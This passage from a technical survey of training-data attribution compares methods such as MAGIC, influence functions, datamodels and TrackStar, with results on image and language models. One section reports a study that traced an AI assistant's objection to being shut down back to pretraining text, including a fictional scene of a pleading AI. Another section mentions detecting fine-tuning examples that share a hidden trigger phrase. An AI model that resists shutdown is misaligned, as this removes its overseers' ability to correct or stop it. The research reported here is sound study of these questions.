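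*Small edits, large models* (2026) applied MAGIC to fine-tuning documents and repeated the calculation with several seeds, because the scores depended on document order. Its earlier pilot work suggested that scores from one seed can contain noise that checks within the same run don't reveal.

### The cost of each forecast

For each measured quantity, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC computed the scores for one test image in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. However, MAGIC's compute rises in proportion to the number of test images, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises. Separate MAGIC forecasts for 500 customer questions would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 fine-tuning runs. A forecast of the average loss on all 500 needs only one sweep, because the average is a single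 quantity.

A developer with one planned removal is therefore better off retraining, which takes a single run. MAGIC is worthwhile for comparing many possible changes, because the developer can use the same scores to forecast the effect of each one.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the computation needed when there are many test questions. One backward sweep can compute the scores for any weighted combination of questions, so a few well-chosen combinations can approximate the scores for all of them. Each combination also needs a forward pass through the training run. The paper proposes two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves as closely as possible, which favours questions with large scores, while SPELL counts every question equally and is designed to give a high LDS. Each did better at its own goal than the alternatives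 tested on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

If the measured combinations account for a share $s$ of the squared size of a question's scores, the LDS for that question should be about $\sqrt{s}$ times what full MAGIC would achieve. Capturing a quarter of the squared size would still give about half the LDS.

### Training language models from scratch

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch, and it failed over a full run. Their smaller model had 86 million parameters and trained for 30,518 steps. During the backward sweep, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over the whole run, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3\times10^{38}$. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite.

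Capping the running derivative kept the scores finite but didn't make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 subsets per seed, neither was distinguishable from zero. Capping also changes the derivative, which MAGIC is meant to compute exactly.

Forecasts over short parts of the run were much more accurate. Starting from four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, the researchers forecast the effect of removing data from the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for every checkpoint and at least 0.99 for three of the four. A simpler method that multiplied gradients at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same subsets. These forecasts cover only the effect of data used in those 100 steps, measured at the end of them, so they don't show how the same data would affect the finished model.

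Accuracy with the smaller model fell to −0.08 when the researchers extended the window to 400 steps. They used smaller batches in the longer windows to keep the amount of data fixed, so either the window length or the batch size could have caused the drop.

### The wrong optimizer and the learning rate

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where the errors in unrolling come from. For ground truth, they removed one example from a single update, kept every other batch the same, and measured the change in loss at the end of the run. This isolates the example's effect at that step, whereas removing it from the dataset would remove it from every pass if it is used more than once.

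They divide the errors by cause:

- Configuration errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- System errors come from the computer, such as rounding. They were relatively small.

The main configuration error was assuming the wrong optimizer. Most earlier unrolling methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on random batches, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. Removing an example from an AdamW update changes both the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages, which affect later updates. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence, which tracks changes in the parameters and both averages together. It takes about three times the memory and compute of the SGD version.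 The table gives its rank correlation with the ground truth at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
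| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the right optimizer improved every result, but the learning rate often mattered more. Larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. On the two networks trained on digits, AdamW-influence ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, at all three learning rates tested. It did worse for examples seen earlier, which were followed by more training steps.

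The Llama result's rise from 0.28 to 0.67 is less encouraging than it looks, because the model probably changed very little during training. It was trained on only 512 examples in batches of 8, which makes 64 updates, and the learning rate was supposed to rise gradually over the first 100 updates. The rate would therefore never have reached even its stated value of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Developers choose a learning rate that trains the model well, and that rate may be too high for accurate forecasts.

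Several differences could explain why MAGIC scored 0.97 on the larger Gemma-2B. MAGIC uses the actual optimizer and computes the derivative exactly, while AdamW-influence approximates the curvature and, for Llama, kept only a small random selection of parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom also made training smoother and removed about 2,700 examples at a time instead of one. Deng and colleagues did not include MAGIC in their analysis, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

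They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On the digit networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this also works for language models, a developer could see which scores to distrust.

### Forecasting the spread across runs

A developer who doesn't know the seed of the next run may want to know the range of likely results as well as the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this kind of forecasting "distributional training data attribution". They train the model with many seeds, use unrolling to predict how the data change would shift each result, and compare the original set of results with the shifted set. The comparison can use the average, the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results must move to turn one distribution into the other.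 For a small network that predicts concrete strength, the forecast distribution was closer to the results of retraining than the original was. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make the results vary less, and the results did vary less when they retrained without those examples.

This also suggests that the poor leave-one-out results in the previous section may reflect noise in the check rather than bad forecasts. In their own experiments, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well.

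Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that unrolling leads to the influence formula if training lasts long enough, even when the loss is not convex and has many minima. The recursion shows roughly why. Near a minimum, the gradients and curvature settle down, and the carried effect stops changing when

$$r=(I-\eta H)\,r-\eta\nabla\ell_i,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad Hr=-\nabla\ell_i.$$

If $H$ has an inverse, the solution is $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, as in the influence formula. Other minima don't matter, because the calculation concerns only the one this run reached. If the loss is perfectly flat in some directions, $H$ has no inverse and nothing erases earlier effects along those directions, so $r$ can keep a component that depends on the history of the run. The influence formula omits this component.

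The proof replaces convexity with other conditions. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for training to keep making progress. The run must approach a local minimum quickly enough, and the example's gradient there must have no component in the flat directions. If the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the unrolled effect is likely to grow without limit.

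On the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions contributed almost nothing to the measured quantity. The correlation is evidence that the two estimates agree after long training, but it doesn't test whether either one predicts the effect of retraining. The developer's short fine-tuning run may also stop well before the estimates agree. In the regression, both methods predict a change of 0.046 from removing (1,1) once training has converged, but when the slope is 1.5, the influence formula's prediction is still about twice the unrolled one.

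## Forecasting large removals and added data

The methods described so far forecast the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. This assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. The assumption is often good enough for small changes, but even MAGIC, which uses exact derivatives, became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data.

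### Two examples that teach the same thing

Suppose two of the developer's 10,000 examples teach the model to offer refunds, and either one is enough. The measured quantity is 1 if the model offers refunds and 0 if it doesn't. Removing only one example leaves it at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The sum of these effects is also zero, which implies that removing both examples will change nothing, but the model stops offering refunds.

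A linear datamodel fitted on random halves of the data makes different mistakes. Including one of the two examples raises the measured quantity by 1 if the other is absent and doesn't change it if the other is present. Each example therefore gets the average effect, 0.5, as its weight, and the best-fitting constant is 0.25.

| Examples present | Actual | Forecast from leave-one-out effects | Forecast from linear datamodel |
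|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The datamodel is wrong by 0.25 in every row. It does predict the right drop from removing both examples, from 1.25 to 0.25, but only because there are exactly two. With $k$ interchangeable examples, each one changes the output only in subsets that lack all the others, so its weight is $1/2^{k-1}$. The true drop from removing all of them is always 1, but the predicted drop is $k/2^{k-1}$, which is 0.5 for four examples and 0.02 for ten.

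### Influence functions on large groups

Most groups in real data don't overlap this completely. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores with logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples. For each dataset, they removed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. To make the task hard, they chose some groups whose examples shared a feature value or came from one cluster, and others that contained the examples with the most influence on a single test case.

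The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the wide range of group sizes probably raised it. The predicted effects were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. In a separate test on naturally occurring groups, each made up of the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86.

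As in the three-point regression, the predictions are too small because they leave out the loss of curvature when the examples are removed. For $k$ identical examples in a linear regression, each with leverage $h$, the exact effect of removing them all is the sum of their individual estimates divided by $1-kh$. If ten copies have a leverage of 0.09 each, the sum is only a tenth of the true effect. Correcting each score for its own leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins propose, would multiply the sum by only 1.1.

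Recalculating the curvature without the group gave much better predictions, but this requires a new matrix inversion for every group. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the summed influence could have the wrong sign. The high correlations therefore depend on the data, and the researchers left open whether they extend to neural networks. The best evidence that they can extend to neural networks is that datamodels successfully predicted the effects of targeted removals on CIFAR-10.

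### Accounting for overlap

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a second term to the usual estimate. If $\delta$ is the predicted movement of the parameters when the group is removed, the predicted change in the measured quantity is

$$\nabla\phi^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_{\phi}\,\delta,$$

where $H_\phi$ is the curvature of the measured quantity. Because $\delta$ is a sum over the group's members, the second term includes a product for every pair. When the measured quantity is a loss that curves upwards, the product is positive for two examples that move the parameters in similar directions. The paper tested this on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model, the largest model being ResNet-9. Including the second term gave the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, by as much as 0.67 over the usual estimate.

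However, $\delta$ is still a straight-line estimate. In the three-point regression, the measured quantity is the slope, which has no curvature, so the new term is zero and the error remains. The term also corrects nothing for the two refund examples if the model already fits both perfectly, because their gradients, and therefore $\delta$, are zero.

Heidari and colleagues instead learned the interactions from retrained models. They divided the training data of a small transformer into 24 groups. Each question required two facts, and the model could learn each fact from any of three groups. After fitting datamodels to the results of training on 1,024 subsets, they forecast the effect of removing all three groups for one fact.

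| Datamodel | Error on random subsets | Error on removing all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| With a few selected pairs and triples | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The first error is relative to the variance of the results, and the second is in units of the log-probability of the right answer. Both datamodels with triples were more accurate than the linear one on random subsets but less accurate on the joint removal, which shows that tests on random subsets can mislead. The tensor train multiplies one small matrix per group, which lets it represent interactions among many groups with few parameters. It was the most accurate on both tests, but an error of 1.40 in log-probability still puts the predicted probability off by a factor of four.

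The gain was smaller on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music. A related datamodel explained 67% of the variance in held-out results, compared with 58% for the linear datamodel. A simpler precaution for the developer is to group near-identical answers and estimate one effect for each group. This works only if each group includes every copy, since one missed refund example could preserve the behaviour.

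### Attribution decay

As a dataset grows, more of its examples have near-substitutes, so removing any one example should matter less. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They call the effect "attribution decay".

Retraining without each image in turn would have taken far too much computation, so they used a design from their earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They trained several diffusion models on different parts of the data and averaged the models' predictions. To remove an image, they switched off every model trained on it.

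The method depends on how it assigns images to models. Suppose there are four models and each image goes to two of them, with no two images assigned to the same pair. Removing an image that went to models 1 and 2 leaves models 3 and 4, and every other image went to at least one of those. Four models can handle only six images this way, but 20 models with each image in ten of them can handle 184,756. The method can also treat all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist as a single unit to remove.

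Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. For each generated image, they kept the random noise fixed, removed one unit at a time, and recorded the largest resulting change. On average, this change shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The trend was clearer when they compared the images' pixels ($R^2$ of 0.85) than their content (0.59). It also held when the units removed were people or artists.

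One possible explanation is that a single image is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. To test this, they divided each dataset, regardless of size, into 96 units, so that each removal took away about the same fraction. The largest change still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

Switching off the models that saw a chosen image removes all of its influence, but the result differs from a model retrained on everything else, because some of those models also saw other images and removing them changes the balance among the images that remain. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, enough to leave out every image in turn from sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The largest change was again smaller for the larger set, which supports the trend, though only at sizes far below those of the largest ensembles.

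Removing one image or one artist from a large training set therefore seems likely to leave most generated images almost unchanged. There are exceptions. Earlier work found that image generators trained on about a billion images still produce a near-copy of a training image about once in a million generated images. The finding doesn't apply to large removals. If redundancy is the cause, as Dai and Gifford suspect, removing thousands of images together could have a large effect even if removing any one of them has none.

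They think other kinds of model probably behave the same way, because the redundancy is in the data, but they tested only image generators. Language models trained on repetitive web text may well show the same decay. A fact that appears in only one document would presumably be an exception, and a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples could contain many such facts.

### Scoring data before using it

An influence function can also score an example the model has never seen, because the formula needs only the example's gradient at the current parameters. That gradient is near zero if the model already fits the example well, so a document that would help one model can have little effect on another.

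Koh and colleagues note that influence functions tend to overestimate the effect of adding data and underestimate the effect of removing it. In the three-point regression, the estimated effect of (3,6) on the slope was 0.230, well below the true effect of removing it. Adding a second copy raises the slope by only 0.140, because the new copy also adds curvature. For ten extra copies, the summed forecast is a slope of 3.94, but the true slope is 1.95, and no number of copies could push it above 2. Rewriting an example combines a removal and an addition, so its forecast can contain both errors.

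A more direct way to score a candidate is to train the current model on it briefly and measure the change in loss on a set of reference tasks. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, do this for a sample of web documents during pretraining, then train a small model to predict the results for the other documents from their text. This method doesn't require approximating the curvature, but it measures only the immediate effect. As in the three-step regression, later training can shrink that effect, and the same document may have a different effect at another stage.

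Overlap between documents matters even in small selections. Yu and colleagues compared choosing documents by their individual effects with choosing them for their joint effect, and the two selections diverged after about a hundred documents, less than one batch in modern pretraining. Their small model therefore lowers a document's predicted value if it resembles one already chosen.

### What data selection shows about predicted gains

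*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used linear datamodels to choose pretraining data from about 217 million passages of web text. It estimated the datamodel weights with TRAK on four small language models, averaged them over examples of the target tasks, and kept the passages predicted to reduce loss on those tasks the most. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected data matched the average benchmark score of a model trained on randomly selected data with twice the compute. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and other "high quality" sources did no better than random selection.

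The gains depended on the target tasks, which included reading comprehension. Accuracy on NewsQA, a test of questions about news articles, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. A forecast of better performance on the target tasks therefore does not imply that the model will be better overall.

Two later studies compared individual scores with scores that allow for overlap. Yu and colleagues pretrained models on web text that had already been heavily filtered. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* chose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are on different scales in the two studies.

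| Model | Random data | Individual scores | Scores allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million parameters, pretrained | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.235 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

On Llama, choosing examples by ordinary influence scores was worse than choosing at random, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 47% to 19%. The two influence methods differed only in the interaction term, so redundant selections probably caused the failure. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the top-scoring images came from only a few of the ten classes.

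It is less clear why individual scores worked well in *DsDm*. Its selections were much larger, and averaging over four models may have made its scores more reliable. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, allowing for overlap added only 0.004, which seed noise could plausibly explain.

These experiments all test whether the selected data is better than other data, which is easier than predicting how much better it is. *DsDm* provides some evidence that the ranking was right. Performance on the target tasks fell as Engstrom and colleagues included more of the lower-ranked passages, and for one task, training on the lowest-ranked passages gave worse results than training on random ones. A developer could reasonably use such scores to choose which 500 new answers to add, but would still need a trial run to find out how much they help.

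### When the model's behaviour decides what data comes next

Everything so far assumes that changing one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers and the rewards they receive, so changing an early example also changes the answers it later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two questions that have the same answer when the dataset is fixed. One is what would happen in a replay, where the altered model trains on the same log of later data. The other is what would happen in an intervention, where the altered model collects new data.

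In a hypothetical case, a support model trains on one rated answer, then writes a second answer and trains on that too. The second answer may be detailed or brief, and detailed answers make better training data.

| | With the first example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second answer is detailed | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Final score if it is detailed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Final score if it is brief | 0.50 | 0.52 |
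| Average final score | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A replay predicts that removing the first example will raise the final score by 0.02, whichever answer is in the log. But removing it also makes a detailed answer less likely, which lowers the average score by 0.04, for a net drop of 0.02. Rege proves that the effects found by replay and by intervention can have opposite signs even in a two-round bandit, a simple problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

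In general, the influence of an example is

$$\text{average replay influence}+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c),$$

where $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which its probability changes with the example's weight, and $F(c)$ is the measured quantity after training on it. Methods that work from a fixed log, including exact unrolling, leave out the second term. Better replays can't recover it. Rege shows that two environments can agree on the result of every possible replay, and on how likely each sequence originally was, but still differ in the true effect.

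The log can be enough if the model affects later data only through its own answers, and the probabilities of those answers are known. Reinforcement learning with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed reward rule is one example. One can then weight each logged sequence by its probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the original, provided the original model could have produced every sequence the altered one might. These weights can become extreme over a long run. If the altered model were 1% more likely to give each of 1,000 logged answers, that sequence would count about 21,000 times as much. The log is not enough if the prompts or rewards depend on the model's internal state in some unknown way.

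Replay is more accurate when the learning rate is small. Rege shows that if the learner keeps some chance of choosing each option, the error in the bandit shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate should cut the error to about a quarter. These proofs cover small, finite problems and don't show how large the missing term is for a language model. Rege also analyses a compromise that lets the altered model affect the next few rounds of data, then treats later data as if the original model were collecting it. Its error is small if the change's effects on later data fade quickly.

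## Testing influence scores on language models

Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model to check a forecast, so they have often tested influence scores on easier tasks. Suppose the developer's support model wrongly promises a customer a refund. An attribution method could find the training examples about refunds, rank examples by how much removing them would change the answer, or predict the size of the change. Success at the first task is weak evidence that a method can do either of the other two.

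### What changes with scale

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text. At 32-bit precision, one full gradient takes about 32 gigabytes, so storing one per passage would take almost 12 million terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the full set still took up 87 terabytes. Accuracy was still improving as they kept more numbers per gradient, but they didn't have the memory to keep more.

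Computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus is also expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* estimates that it would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. Researchers therefore score only a sample of the corpus, or only passages that share words with the question. The second method misses influential passages that make a similar point in different words.

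*OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of training tokens in real time, but only for verbatim matches with the model's output. These matches can show where a phrase appeared in the data, but not what the model would do if that text were removed. The search is possible because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. Most commercial developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't compute influence scores for it.

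Retraining is the hardest part to scale. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider even the LDS infeasible for all but the smaller language models.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC to score pretraining text for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most questions, the researchers scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. They made this practical by compressing the gradients of many questions, holding them all in memory, and computing each training gradient only once.

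The results suggested that larger models generalise more abstractly. One test examined why an AI assistant would object to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences merely shared words with the assistant's answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene in which an AI called Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay.

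Influence was also spread over many sequences. An influence of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would make the whole answer about 10% more likely. Few sequences exceeded 0.1, and none reached 1 for the eight questions the researchers plotted. If these numbers are right, removing any one sequence would barely change the answer.

The researchers could check EK-FAC's scores only on smaller models. They compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response for small regression and image models, and for five questions on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower iterative solver, and more accurate than multiplying the raw gradients.

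They did not compare the scores with retraining, partly because of the cost and partly because they accepted the argument of Bae and colleagues that influence functions estimate this response instead. They left open how well the response describes training, and expected it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. The study is good evidence that EK-FAC estimates the response well at 810 million parameters, but not that its scores predict what a retrained 52-billion-parameter model would do.

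The published examples may also look more convincing than the full rankings. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, and the researchers usually left them out of the examples. They did not know whether those sequences' scores were errors or reflected real influence.

### Finding the text that states a fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the retrieval check for language models. They fine-tuned a model on sentences stating facts it could not already state. On real facts, the keyword search BM25 beat gradient methods and methods that compare the model's internal representations.

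They gave two reasons why real facts favour keyword search. The model may already partly know a fact, so the new sentences teach it little and have small gradients. The question and the sentence also tend to share words. In a second test, they invented entities and wrote their names in several ways, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". Attribution methods were much more competitive in this test.

Akyürek and colleagues gave each method a short list of candidates, which makes the task easier. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distractors per fact and measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This measure is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK's score was 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

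Their own method, TrackStar, did far better. It divides each gradient by the optimizer's running estimate of its usual size, compresses it with a random projection, and corrects for curvature. The correction gives less weight to directions that all the test questions share, such as those that reflect common wording. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1 and takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test question's.

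They then ran the tail-patch test, taking the extra training step on each of the top ten passages separately. The table shows the average change in the probability of the right answer (in percentage points) and the mean reciprocal rank.

| Method | Rank score, Wikipedia | Change in answer | Rank score, web corpus | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko (text similarity) | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
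| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was clearly better at finding text that stated the fact, but the text TrackStar retrieved changed the model's answer more. It even had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact.

### Can a document support an answer without stating it?

Chang and colleagues conclude that stating a fact differs from influencing an answer. A passage that gives a man's birthplace as Amsterdam can make a model more likely to answer that he speaks Dutch. Text that often mentions New York may make "New York" a more likely answer to any question about cities. About 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. But some results were plainly noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about video games and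 comics.

The argument is plausible, but the extra training step is a biased test of it. A small step on a passage changes the loss on the answer by roughly the product of their two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test therefore favors gradient methods over BM25. It also uses a finished model that has already trained on the web passages twice, so a passage that taught the model a fact may have little effect when the model trains on it again.

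The result also depends on the details of the test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a small GPT-2-style model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia. One step on BM25's top ten passages together changed the probability of a generated sentence by 57% of its original value. TrackStar's passages changed it by 8.9%, and random passages by 8.8%. The researchers counted increases and decreases alike, attributed whole sentences instead of short answers, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the questions. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Determining which method found the passages that mattered would require retraining the model without them.

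### Removing indirect evidence of grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability.

For each phenomenon, they followed these steps:

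1. Train a model with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.
2. Score every sentence with EK-FAC by its effect on the model's preference for the grammatical version, using up to 500 of the pairs.
3. Set aside sentences that directly show the phenomenon, according to hand-written rules.
4. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the corpus.
5. Retrain from the same starting parameters and test on the other pairs.

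They repeated this with five differently initialised models. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, or 60,000 chosen by BM25. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, they also removed 60,000 of those examples. This design requires retraining at least 250 models.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones on all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the ones BM25 chose. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

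This is strong evidence that text can support a behaviour without directly showing it, and that influence scores can find such text. The chosen sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, but they met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

Several of the largest drops were on phenomena that the original models had not learned well. Accuracy was 55% on one and 31% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A large drop from these levels means that the retrained model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentence. Removing all the training data that pushes a preference one way can tilt it the other way, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that the model lost something it had learned.

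High-scoring indirect evidence also had a larger effect than the direct examples, but this doesn't show that direct examples matter less in general. The researchers chose the direct examples at random and left the other direct examples in the corpus, while they chose the indirect evidence for its high scores.

### Recovering grammar and facts in larger corpora

*Under the Influence* used retraining to establish which text a model had learned from, then tested whether influence scores could find that text. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular phenomenon or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each one, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

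They tried TrackStar, K-FAC and a plain comparison of gradients. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. At the largest scale, the best results were:

| Target | Top ten from the removed set | How BM25 compared |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
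| Words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was the best for facts, and the plain gradient comparison was generally the weakest. BM25 did poorly on facts partly because the researchers used the difference between two scores. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves little except the word "France", so any sentence about France looks relevant.

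Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts, only 19% mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Dai and her co-authors' results might suggest that the sentences that don't mention both are indirect evidence, but *Under the Influence* didn't test this by removing the high-scoring sentences. Some look more like a side effect of scaling every gradient to length 1, which favours very short texts that contain the right name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

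The factual results may also understate how well influence scores work. The full Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong, but accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, so it must have gained about 158 correct answers on other facts. The researchers attribute such gains to removing competing answers. For example, a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the Czech capital. Some gains could also be due to chance, since each model was trained only once, with its own data order. If so, some of the 261 losses were also due to chance, and no method could have traced them to the removed sentences.

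### Removing the text behind facts

Another retraining test suggests that some failures at fact tracing come from the scores themselves. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reused Akyürek's real facts, removed the highest-ranked documents, and retrained with eight seeds. After the largest removal, factual accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's ranking and by 30% with EK-FAC's.

The researchers then changed the loss they used to compute gradients. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

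$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The usual gradient scales each token's contribution by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. When the model is 99% sure of a token, this factor shrinks the token's contribution to a hundredth. A document that taught the model a fact can therefore score low because the model learned the fact well. Using the log-odds gradient removes the factor, which increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, combining the log-odds gradient with a score based on only each document's top ten tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

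A document with a surprisingly high rank sometimes does support the answer indirectly, but the ranking can also simply be poor. In this case, a different score found documents that mattered more. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained small models without the top-ranked passages. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, but they tested only four generated sentences.

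### Negative results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions generally fail on language models. They used a low-rank method to fine-tune two models with about seven billion parameters, then tested whether three gradient-based methods could pick out harmful examples, examples of the same class as the test question, and examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. As an alternative, they compared the model's internal representations of the training and test examples.

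In the hardest test of the first kind, 8% of the data was harmful. For harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, the gradient methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, while the representation method did so 97.7% of the time. Two of the gradient methods did so 0.3% of the time or less, far below the 8% expected from choosing at random, which suggests a systematic error. One possible cause is that examples with large gradients came near the top of every ranking. Chang and colleagues had this problem until they scaled gradients to the same length.

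Li and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **The curvature correction does little.** With enough damping, the inverse curvature is nearly the same in every direction. This fits their finding that methods with and without the correction gave similar results. It doesn't apply to directions whose curvature is well above the damping, and they didn't test EK-FAC.
- **Fine-tuning may not have converged.** The accuracy of the gradient methods changed erratically during training. This is the early-stopping problem in another form.
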